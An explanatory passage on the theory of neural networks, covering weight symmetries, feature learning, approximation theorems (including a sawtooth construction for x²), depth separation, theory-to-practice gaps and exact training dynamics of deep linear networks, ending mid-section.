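# What Gradient-Trained Neural Networks Learn: Theories of Their Internal Representations

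## What training changes in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes on the result. Neurons are arranged in layers: the first receives the input, the last produces the output, and those in between are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them little by little until the outputs match a set of examples. Image classifiers work this way, and so do large language models, which have billions of weights.

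Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training rule, but not what the hidden layers end up doing. People often complain that trained layers are hard to interpret, and that networks seem to use more neurons, weights or layers than the task needs. Following the training of a small network by hand helps show where either problem could come from.

### A small network and one step of training

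A network with one hidden layer has two sets of weights, so it usually goes by the name of a two-layer network. With m hidden neurons it computes

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

Here x is the input, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ is a constant called its bias, and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinearity like this, the hidden layer would add nothing, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂) (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

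Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A common choice is the squared error, L = ½(f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the network's output and y is the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast L changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient: new weight = old weight − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate.

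Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, no biases, and a single number as input, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. The function it should learn is 1.5|x|, and the only training example is x = 2, y = 3.

- The hidden neurons output 2 and 0, so f(2) = 2, the error is −1 and the loss is 0.5.
- The gradient for a₁ is error × hidden value = −1 × 2 = −2. The gradient for w₁ is error × a₁ × x = −1 × 1 × 2 = −2.
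- The second neuron outputs zero at x = 2, and small changes to its weights leave it there, so both its gradients are zero.
- With η = 0.1, a₁ and w₁ both rise to 1.2. The hidden neurons now output 2.4 and 0, the network answers 2.88, and the loss drops to 0.0072.

A layer's representation of an input is the list of activation values it produces for that input. In the example, the representation of x = 2 went from (2, 0) to (2.4, 0). The layer transformation is the function that turns one representation into the next, and it is determined by the layer's weights and nonlinearity. In interpretability research, "feature" mostly means a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in activation space, which has one coordinate per neuron. Zhao uses the word for the coordinates themselves, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues,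 2026) still lists a formal definition among the field's open problems. Feature learning is easier to define. It means that the hidden representations change during training, rather than staying fixed while only the output weights are fitted to them. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Four questions that come apart

The toy network already separates four questions that discussions of neural networks often run together.

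A network's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute with some choice of weights. Two neurons are enough to compute 1.5|x|, with both outgoing weights raised to 1.5. Universal approximation theorems show that, with enough neurons, a network can approximate nearly any function one could want. Training does not necessarily find the weights for that function, however. If x = 2 is the only example, gradient descent brings the slope on the right to 1.5 but leaves the slope on the left unchanged, because the second neuron gets no gradient. The training loss still goes to zero, but generalisation, the network's performance on inputs outside the training set, is poor. At x = −2, the network outputs 2 when the correct value is 3.

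None of this determines what the hidden layer contains. A slope of 1.5 on the right could come from w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 1.5, w₁ = 1.5 and a₁ = 1, or any other pair with the same product.

Zhao also separates approximation, optimisation and generalisation, because a good predictor may exist that no practical algorithm can find. The monograph adds a fourth heading, "representation", for the structure in data, architecture or training that makes natural problems easier than arbitrary ones. This is a broader subject than the contents of the hidden layers, which are constrained surprisingly little by the answers about approximation, optimisation and generalisation.

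### One function, many hidden layers

A ReLU network computes the same function after either of two changes to its weights. One is to reorder the neurons of a hidden layer, keeping each neuron's weights with it, which has no effect because the neurons' contributions are summed. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), the two factors cancel. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calculates that a layer of d neurons has d! orderings and d free scaling factors, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings and ten continuous scaling factors. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, for some networks, a region of weight settings with positive volume has no other symmetries, though settings outside it may have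 more.

Reordering the neurons doesn't matter when studying the layer as a whole, because it keeps every distance and angle between the representations of different inputs. Rescaling can change these distances and angles, because it changes how much each neuron counts in comparisons between inputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how large these changes can be in networks with one hidden layer. In one example, they start with a network that solves XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They add a neuron with outgoing weight zero, duplicate it and scale up both copies. The output stays the same for every input, but the new neurons can dominate the table of similarities between inputs. Two networks with exactly the same function can have nearly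 uncorrelated tables, and the range of possible tables grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a limit.

Even in a linear network, many different hidden representations can produce the same outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made the items' hidden representations form the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. They also prove that low generalisation error does not require hidden representations to reflect the task's structure, so good performance on new data is no evidence that the representations reflect it.

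These examples were constructed, and gradient descent has no particular reason to produce them. But ordinary training runs also produce networks that differ from one another. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden neurons that carries the answer in each network. They tested a candidate set by copying in its activations from a run on another input and checking whether the output switched to that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

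He and colleagues also compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The models had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and their accuracy lay between 91 and 99%. The study tested attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. One head was enough in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the last run, the smallest set the search found had five. Networks can be equally accurate without computing the same function, so some of this variation may reflect differences in behaviour. Even so, the same training procedure clearly produced more than one mechanism.

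### How training picks among them

If so many interiors fit the same function, the starting point and the training rule must decide between them. The cleanest way to see this is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, in which a differential equation describes the motion of the weights: dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights. In the toy network, gradient flow keeps the quantity w₁² − a₁² constant throughout training. The reason is the rescaling symmetry, and Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities for much larger networks. Compare two starts that compute the same function, one with w₁ = a₁ = 1 and the other with the first neuron rescaled by c = 3:

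| Start (w₁, a₁) | End (w₁, a₁) | Hidden value at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.22, 1.22 | 2 → 2.45 | 2 → 3 |
| 3, 0.33 | 3.02, 0.50 | 6 → 6.04 | 2 → 3 |

The two networks' outputs match each other both before and after training. In the first network, the hidden representation grows by 22%. In the second, it moves by less than 1%, and nearly all of the change in output comes from the outgoing weight. Researchers call training lazy when hidden representations barely move and rich when they change substantially.

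Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by a small factor (0.1), the weights had to move far, and they clustered around the directions of the three neurons being imitated. With a large factor (30), tiny changes to the weights were enough to reduce the loss. Only the network with the small factor, the rich one, learned structure in its hidden layer that an interpreter might find.

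Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, also affects what a network learns by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. Among all pairs with w₁a₁ = 1.5, the equal pair has the smallest sum of squares, 3.0 compared with about 9.4 for the lopsided network in the table. Simon and colleagues explain that, with very weak decay and very long training, a network first fits the data and then moves slowly towards the smallest weights that keep the fit. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the smallest weights for a given function produce only one hidden geometry, whatever the width, in which each feature is weighted by its contribution to the output. The freedom described in the previous section therefore disappears at these minima, but the theorem covers only exact minima in networks with one hidden layer, and a finite training run may not reach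 one. In the toy network, decay also shrinks the idle second neuron's weights towards zero, because no gradient counteracts it, and the network loses the output it had on the left.

### What "hard to interpret" and "inefficient" mean

Both words need something to measure. For interpretability there are two tests, and a unit can pass one and fail the other.

One test asks whether a short description of a unit predicts when the unit is active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, in which only the dogs and the cat activate a neuron. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" if we only check whether the pictures that activate the neuron fit the description, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" if we only check whether the pictures that fit the description activate the neuron. Dividing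 the number of pictures that do both by the number that do either gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, which correctly ranks "pet" first. Of the 18 measures they examined, only five passed two basic checks against descriptions that are too narrow or too broad.

A reasonable measure can mislead when the test items reveal the answer. In one common procedure, a language model reads a description of a unit, sees a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scored such items with a rule that ignores the description and counts the marks, given the number of marks on the negative examples. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen does not show that published rankings of units are wrong, but a high score by itself is weak evidence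 that a description is accurate.

The other test is to edit the network by switching a unit off or on. If the unit's description is correct, the edit should have the effect one would expect. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask researchers to use interpretations to predict such effects in advance. The activation transplants by He and colleagues are edits of this kind.

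The result of either test depends on the unit of analysis. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines recurrent networks that perform several cognitive tasks. Individual neurons in these networks show no division of labour, but combinations of neurons do. Some combinations support one task but not another, while others support the second but not the first. Testing only single neurons can therefore miss structure in a layer.

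A network is efficient to the extent that removing neurons, weights or layers raises its loss. Theiss and colleagues define the extreme case, calling a network overparameterised if function-preserving changes can make it narrower, and irreducible if they cannot. For example, two copies of a neuron with outgoing weights 0.5 and 1 can merge into one with outgoing weight 1.5. Large networks can rarely be reduced this exactly, so one cannot judge a claim that half the weights are superfluous without knowing how much the loss rose and whether the remaining weights were retrained. Parts that can be removed after training may still have been useful during it, since many theorists think surplus parameters are what makes the search for a good solution easy. A compact layer may also be hard to interpret. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, which reduces the number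 of neurons needed but makes each one harder to describe.

### Why small cases

Nobody knows the correct account of a hidden layer in a large language model beforehand, so a wrong interpretation can persist for a long time. Small cases provide an answer to check against, and Simon and colleagues compare them to the hydrogen atom in physics. A network built by hand to compute x² can be used to test whether the weights in a proof resemble the ones training finds. Deep linear networks have exactly solvable training equations, so they can be used to test the order in which a network learns the parts of a task. Wide networks whose target depends on a few input directions can be used to test what rich training gains over lazy training. Modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, is simple enough to test whether researchers can recover a whole learned algorithm. A network with more features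 than neurons can be used to test when sharing neurons helps. Comparing two networks that draw the same picture, one evolved and one trained, tests the effect of the search method. Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on toy models may fail on larger ones. Researchers have to test this on image classifiers, word vectors and language models, usually without a known answer and with only predictions, edits and removals as evidence.

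## Approximation theorems and a network for the function x²

Approximation theory studies which functions networks can express and how many neurons they need to do so, but not how networks are trained. Its best-known result, the universal approximation theorem, is much too weak to explain why neural networks work, though people often cite it as the explanation. The curve y = x² is enough to show the theorem's limits.

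### The universal approximation theorem

Fix an activation function σ, the nonlinear rule that each neuron applies, and suppose it is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every closed and bounded set K of inputs, every continuous function f on K and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a number of neurons N and weights such that the network

φ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

stays within ε of f(x) at every x in K. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1. Moshe Leshno and co-authors showed in 1993 that any continuous non-polynomial activation will do.

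In the theorem's quantifiers, N comes after f and ε, so it may depend on both, and no single width works for all functions. The weights come last, and the theorem guarantees only that they exist. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the theorem leaves open both how many neurons a given accuracy requires and how to find the weights.

Polynomials fail because adding neurons does not raise the degree. If σ has degree 3, every sum of such neurons is a polynomial of degree at most 3. Extra layers remove this limit, because composing polynomials raises the degree. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that deep networks built from a broad family of well-behaved functions are universal exactly when at least one of those functions is not affine, where affine means a linear map plus a constant.

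It is easy to see why the theorem holds for sigmoids with a single input. Raising a neuron's incoming weight makes its S-curve steeper, until it is nearly a step. The difference of two steps is a bump, whose height is set by the outgoing weights. A row of these bumps can approximate any continuous curve. If the slope of the curve never exceeds ρ, about ρ/ε steps are enough to keep the error within ε.

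In d dimensions the same argument needs about (ρ/ε)^d cells, as Zhao calculates, and the network becomes a lookup table. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a grid with spacing 0.01 has 100 points on a unit interval and 10¹⁰ in a five-dimensional unit cube.

### Ten straight pieces

A ReLU network with one input computes a curve made of straight pieces. The obvious way to approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 is therefore to mark the points 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 on the parabola and join them up. The first piece has slope 1/n and each later piece is steeper than the one before by 2/n, so the weights can be written down directly:

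f(x) = (1/n)·ReLU(x) + (2/n)·[ReLU(x − 1/n) + … + ReLU(x − (n−1)/n)]

Between two neighbouring points a and b, the straight line lies above the parabola by (x − a)(b − x). The gap is largest in the middle, where it equals 1/(4n²). Ten neurons give ten pieces and a maximum error of 0.0025.

Choosing better weights barely reduces the error. Over an interval of width h, any straight line misses x² by at least h²/8 somewhere, and one of the n pieces must be at least 1/n wide, so the error can't fall below 1/(8n²). Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about three times as many neurons. More generally, Yarotsky (2016) proves in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* that a network with H hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2H)) neurons to approximate any smooth function that isn't a straight line to within ε. Letting the depth grow with the accuracy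 avoids this limit.

### Folding the interval

Yarotsky's deep network for x² builds on a sawtooth function due to Matus Telgarsky.

1. Three neurons make a tooth: g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1). It climbs from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and returns to 0 at x = 1.
2. Feed the result into a second copy of g. As x goes from 0 to 1, g(x) covers the whole interval once upwards and once downwards, so g(g(x)) has two teeth. After s copies the function g_s has 2^(s−1) teeth.
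3. Start the approximation with the straight line f₀(x) = x. It meets the parabola at 0 and 1 and lies ¼ above it at the midpoint.
4. Subtract g₁/4, a tooth of exactly that height. The result touches the parabola at ½ as well, and lies 1/16 above it in the middle of each half. Subtract g₂/16, and carry on:

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

Each step halves the width of the pieces and divides the largest error by four. After m steps the curve has 2^m pieces and an error of 2^(−2m−2), which is about 0.00024 for m = 5. For x = 0.3, where the correct answer is 0.09, the steps go as follows:

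| Step m | g_m(0.3) | Subtracted | f_m(0.3) | Error at 0.3 | Largest error anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.00625 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.00313 | 0.09063 | 0.00063 | 0.00098 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.00039 | 0.09023 | 0.00023 | 0.00024 |

The trick works because the gap between the parabola x² and a chord of width h is h²/4 at the chord's midpoint, wherever the chord lies. One sawtooth with equal teeth therefore corrects every piece at once. For x³, the gaps differ from piece to piece. Yarotsky extends the construction to other functions by using squares to compute products, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). Products give polynomials, which can approximate smooth functions locally. For functions of d variables with n bounded derivatives, the construction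 needs about ε^(−d/n) weights to reach error ε, up to a logarithmic factor, so its size again depends on d.

In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), the deep network for x² has at most five neurons per layer. For m = 5, it uses at most 25 neurons in five layers, only slightly fewer than the 32 that a single-layer network uses for the same accuracy. For m = 10, the deep network uses at most 50 neurons and the single-layer network 1,024, and for m = 15, at most 75 and 32,768.

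At m = 5 the shallow and the deep network compute the same function on the interval, but their hidden layers have little in common. Each shallow neuron measures how far x lies beyond some fixed point. A neuron in the fifth layer of the deep network receives g₄(x), which takes each value between 0 and 1 at sixteen different inputs. Its activity looks scattered when plotted against x, although the layer can be described briefly and exactly as folding the interval once more. A neuron can therefore be part of a simple algorithm even if it is hard to interpret from the inputs that activate it.

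### Functions that escape the grid

The grid count is exponential in the dimension because a merely continuous function can do something different in every cell. In 1993 Andrew Barron found a condition that rules this out. It treats the function as a sum of waves, where f̂(ω) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω, and measures

B(f) = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω

so that fast oscillations cost more than slow ones. If B(f) is finite, then for every k there is a network with one hidden layer of k neurons whose mean squared error on a bounded region is at most C·B(f)²/k. The constant C depends on the size of the region and on conventions, with no factor for the number of grid cells. The typical error falls like 1/√k, so four times as many neurons halve it in any dimension. On a grid in ten dimensions, halving the spacing takes 1,024 times as many cells.

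The proof writes f as an average over infinitely many neurons, then draws k of them at random, much as an opinion poll samples voters. The error shrinks like 1/√k. Since this bound holds on average over the draws, at least one draw must meet it. Again, the argument shows that a good network exists without identifying it.

The bound is useful mainly when B(f) is moderate. For Gaussian bell curves, B(f) can grow as slowly as √d, according to Zhao, but multiplying a wave's frequency by q also multiplies its B(f) by q, and for other functions B(f) may well grow very rapidly with the dimension. The bound also concerns the average error, so a network can satisfy it and still be badly wrong in a small region.

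### What depth buys

The sawtooth also gives the cleanest proof that depth can save neurons. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, shows that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can approximate: the average error is at least 1/64. For k = 20, a deep network with 24,012 neurons does what a 20-layer network with a million neurons cannot. (For small k the theorem has no bite. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 neurons, more than the 1,024 it rules out.)

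The proof bounds the number of times a network's output can oscillate. Adding the outputs of two neurons gives at most the sum of their bends, whereas feeding one layer into another can multiply the number of bends. The number of layers therefore appears in the exponent of the bound, and the number of neurons only in the base. A function with few oscillations cannot follow most of the oscillations of a function with many.

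Functions with millions of teeth may have little practical use. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) partly addresses this concern by showing that a single extra layer makes an exponential difference for certain functions of d variables whose steepness grows only polynomially with d. However, Eldan and Shamir constructed these functions specifically to show that difference.

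Compositional sparsity is a proposed explanation for why depth should help with ordinary tasks. It assumes that many targets are built in stages from functions of only a few variables each, so a deep network can compute the intermediate results in successive layers. For example, a function of eight variables might consist of seven two-variable functions arranged like a knockout tournament, all with two bounded derivatives. At an accuracy of 0.01, Yarotsky's rate gives on the order of 10⁸ weights if one ignores this structure, and about 100 for each of the seven parts if one uses it, leaving aside constants and logarithms. The explanation is good wherever the assumption holds, but approximation theory does not establish which real tasks satisfy it.

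The June 2026 result by Kratsios and colleagues goes further and measures a function's difficulty by the length of a computation instead of by smoothness. Smoothness is a crude measure of difficulty because, by the usual definition, √x is as rough as a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged track of a randomly moving particle. Kratsios and colleagues write the target as a circuit of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and maxima, and replace each operation with a small block of neurons. If a circuit computes the target to accuracy ε, the resulting network computes it to accuracy 2ε, and its size follows from the circuit's. The best algorithm for a function therefore sets an upper bound on the network size it needs. For the shortest routes between all points of a graph, the size grows only like log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. By contrast, the general theory for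 functions of that smoothness gives a power of 1/ε whose exponent grows with the square of the number of points.

For x² their network has a constant size, whatever the accuracy. This doesn't contradict the lower bound above, because the theorem requires an activation that is not made of straight pieces, which excludes ReLU. A smooth activation already contains a little parabola. With softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + e^z), a rounded version of ReLU, two neurons are enough:

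x² ≈ 400·[σ(0.1x) + σ(−0.1x) − 2σ(0)]

This is accurate to about 0.0004 on the interval, one sixth the error of ten ReLU neurons. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number improves the accuracy, but the outgoing weights, here 400, grow without limit as that number approaches zero, because they must magnify an ever smaller difference. The theorem counts neurons and weights, and explicitly leaves out numerical precision and training time. It gives only an upper bound on network size, so a smaller network may exist. For circuits with maxima, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with circuit depth.

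### Weights from a proof and weights from training

In all these proofs, someone who knows the target function chooses the weights. Gradient descent uses only examples, and nothing in the sawtooth construction makes gradient descent likely to find it. The construction also needs precise weights. An error of δ in the first tooth passes through all the later folds and can change the final output by up to δ/2, so seven correct digits in the output require roughly seven correct digits in the weights.

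Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested how well trained networks approximate functions for which approximation theory gives strong guarantees. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, mostly on up to about 1,000 random points, and repeated each experiment 20 times with fresh data. They compared the results with those of compressed sensing, a method that looks for a few important terms among some 3,000 polynomials.

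One test function, exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64), is extremely smooth. Compressed sensing recovered it to nearly eight digits, but no network got beyond three. Even three digits is a weak result here, because the function varies so little that the best constant is already within about 0.6% of it on average.

Part of the shortfall comes from the set-up. Most runs used single-precision arithmetic and stopped once the mean squared error on the training points fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, a typical error of 0.0007, which leaves little room for a fourth digit of accuracy. Compressed sensing also had an advantage, because Adcock and Dexter used the true function to set its error tolerance. But in some tests they used double precision and a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the networks still typically reached no more than four digits of accuracy, so fitting the training points far more closely did not bring a matching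 gain elsewhere.

The networks did better on rougher targets. On a second function of eight variables, the best network had about a fifth of compressed sensing's error. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 where the coordinates add up to zero, compressed sensing failed to converge in two or more dimensions, while the networks reached up to two digits of accuracy.

The jump lets us compare the weights in a proof directly with those that training finds. If z is the sum of the coordinates, the two neurons in ReLU(z/ε) − ReLU(z/ε − 1) produce a rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of ε, with an average error of about √ε. An error of 0.001 therefore requires weights of around a million. The largest weights in the trained networks stayed far smaller. Adcock and Dexter suggest that training may never reach such large weights because it starts from weights near zero and takes ever smaller steps. They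 did not test this explanation separately, but it fits a general pattern in which functions that a small network can express, such as parity functions, can be hard for gradient descent to learn.

Adcock and Dexter also prove that a suitably designed network, trained with a suitable loss, can in principle close the gap and match compressed sensing on very smooth functions. The network imitates the polynomials, so it performs as poorly as they do on functions with jumps. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) extends this kind of theorem to functions whose frequencies lie in a limited band, again with a special architecture and a least-squares type of training.

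### Too few samples for any method

Adcock and Dexter's finding came to be known as the "theory-to-practice gap", but the term also has a second meaning, unrelated to gradient descent. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) consider all functions that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate, meaning that n weights achieve an error of at most n^(−α). They then allow any algorithm that reconstructs an unknown function in this class from m samples.

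To guarantee an error of ε at every point, the algorithm needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, no matter how large α is. In eight dimensions, an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁸ samples, up to a constant. If the class allows unlimited depth, the guaranteed error does not shrink at the rate of any fixed power of m. Intuitively, a small network can produce a narrow spike almost anywhere. The samples miss any spike that falls between them, and the number of places where one could fall grows exponentially with d. Classical polynomial approximation has no such gap, because smooth functions can't have spikes that the samples miss in this way.

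The result for the average error is milder because a narrow spike contributes little to an average. With enough samples, some algorithm, though it may be slow, achieves an error close to m^(−1/2) in any dimension when α is large. No algorithm can guarantee a rate better than m^(−3/2). *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) treats the different ways of measuring error together, sharpens these limits, and extends them to neural operators, which map functions to functions.

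These are worst cases over a vast class of functions, and they apply when all one knows about the target is that networks approximate it well. They can't explain why the networks reached only three digits of accuracy on the smooth function of eight variables. Compressed sensing recovered that function from the same samples, so the samples contained enough information, and the missing accuracy must come from the networks and their training. When a network falls short of its theoretical accuracy, one has to find out whether the cause is too little information in the samples, which more data would help with, or the training, which a better method would help with.

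*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to prove guarantees for gradient descent itself and points out that they must address approximation, optimisation and generalisation together. Several groups proved in 2019 that gradient descent drives the training error of very large networks to its minimum, but Kohler and Krzyżak showed in 2021 that the resulting networks do not generalise well. In 2025 they analysed a weighted sum of the outputs of a huge number of deep networks in parallel, all with random starting weights. Gradient descent then works mainly by selecting the networks that happen to be useful, so it doesn't have to construct anything like a sawtooth, but the whole network must be far larger than the function requires.

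## A deep linear network that can be solved exactly

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear activation functions. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ holds the weights from the input to the hidden layer and W₂ holds those from the hidden layer to the output. Since W₂W₁ is a single matrix, the network can't compute any function that a one-layer linear network couldn't. But the second layer does change how the network learns, and under a few assumptions the equations that describe its training can be solved exactly.

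### A linear function with nonlinear training

The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and computes f(x) = abx. If the target is sx and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². Without the hidden neuron, the network has a single weight w and the loss is ½(s − w)², so gradient flow gives dw/dt = s − w. Starting near zero, w gets halfway to its target after t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whether s is 3 or 1.

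With two weights, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight now changes at a rate proportional to the other's value. When both are tiny, they barely move, even though the error is near its largest, and at a = b = 0 they don't move at all. That point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

### Solving the equations

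Kenji Fukumizu published an exact solution for linear networks in 1998. It requires the starting weights to be balanced in a special way, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that ordinary random weights do not meet this condition. The best-known solution, from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), also requires assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

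The inputs must be whitened, meaning that every input coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The data then affect training only through the matrix Σ, the average of yxᵀ over the examples, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. Like any matrix, Σ has a singular value decomposition:

Σ = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term, or mode, pairs an input direction q with an output direction p. The singular value s is the mode's strength, and the rank of the matrix is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

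The starting weights must be aligned with these modes. W₁ sends each input direction to a hidden direction of its own, at right angles to the others, and W₂ sends that hidden direction on to the matching output direction. The modes then do not disturb one another, and the matrix equations fall apart into copies of the scalar equations, with one pair (a, b) per mode. Finally, the weights start small and balanced, with a = b. For the product u = ab, the product rule gives

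du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Its solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

and u reaches half of s at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). From u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 gets there at t ≈ 1.33 and a mode of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. In a network with both modes, training runs like this:

| Time t | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
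|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The weak mode is still at 5% of its strength when the strong one is almost fully learned. A single layer would learn both at the same relative rate, so the order comes entirely from the extra layer. More depth strengthens this effect. With three weights per mode and the same starting product, the equation becomes du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u), and the halfway times move to about 3.14 for the strong mode and 9.15 for the weak one.

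Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct. From u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the halfway times are 2.49 and 6.91, but each rise takes no longer than before once it starts. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the general pattern. The network stays near a saddle for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the starting size, then moves to the next saddle in a time that does not depend on ρ to leading order. Near each saddle, W₂W₁ is approximately Σ with its weaker modes removed.

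Random starting weights are neither aligned nor balanced, but if they are small, training largely makes them both. While ab is negligible, da/dt ≈ sb and db/dt ≈ sa, so the sum a + b grows like e^(st) and the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−st). The strongest mode also outgrows the others. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that when the weights along the strongest mode reach order 1, those along the other modes are of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the starting size. For strengths s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) calls the effect "silent alignment" because it happens before the loss falls appreciably.

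Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on a task with 32 items arranged in a family tree, each with 1,000 properties to predict. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, but lagged somewhat because the modes at first compete with one another.

### Few directions in large matrices

If training stops after the first step, W₂W₁ is close to a rank-one matrix, however large the two layers are. Gradient descent in effect finds the best rank-one map, then the best rank-two map, and so on until one fits the data, a tendency called the low-rank bias of deep linear networks.

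The bias affects the order in which the network learns modes, but it does not guarantee a low-rank result. If noise in the data gives Σ full rank, a network that trains for long enough learns every mode, including those from noise. Weight decay also changes the end point. With the penalty ½λ(a² + b²), a mode of strength s settles at s − λ, and a mode weaker than λ goes to zero. Simon and colleagues list weight decay among the factors that strengthen the bias, along with small starting weights, greater depth and noisier gradient steps.

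The network's efficiency depends on how one measures it. Suppose the input, hidden layer and output all have 100 dimensions and Σ has rank two. The network has 20,000 weights, but a network with two hidden neurons and 400 weights could compute the same function. Deleting neurons would probably not reveal this, because the two hidden directions are generally spread across all 100 neurons, with each neuron carrying on average a hundredth of each mode. The surplus is visible only in the singular values of the weight matrices.

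### One matrix, many factorisations

The hidden layer is also far from unique. For any invertible matrix C,

W₂W₁ = (W₂C⁻¹)(CW₁)

so one can transform the hidden layer by C and undo the change in the next layer. Reordering and rescaling neurons are special cases. Here are three networks with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, which all compute y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = x₂:

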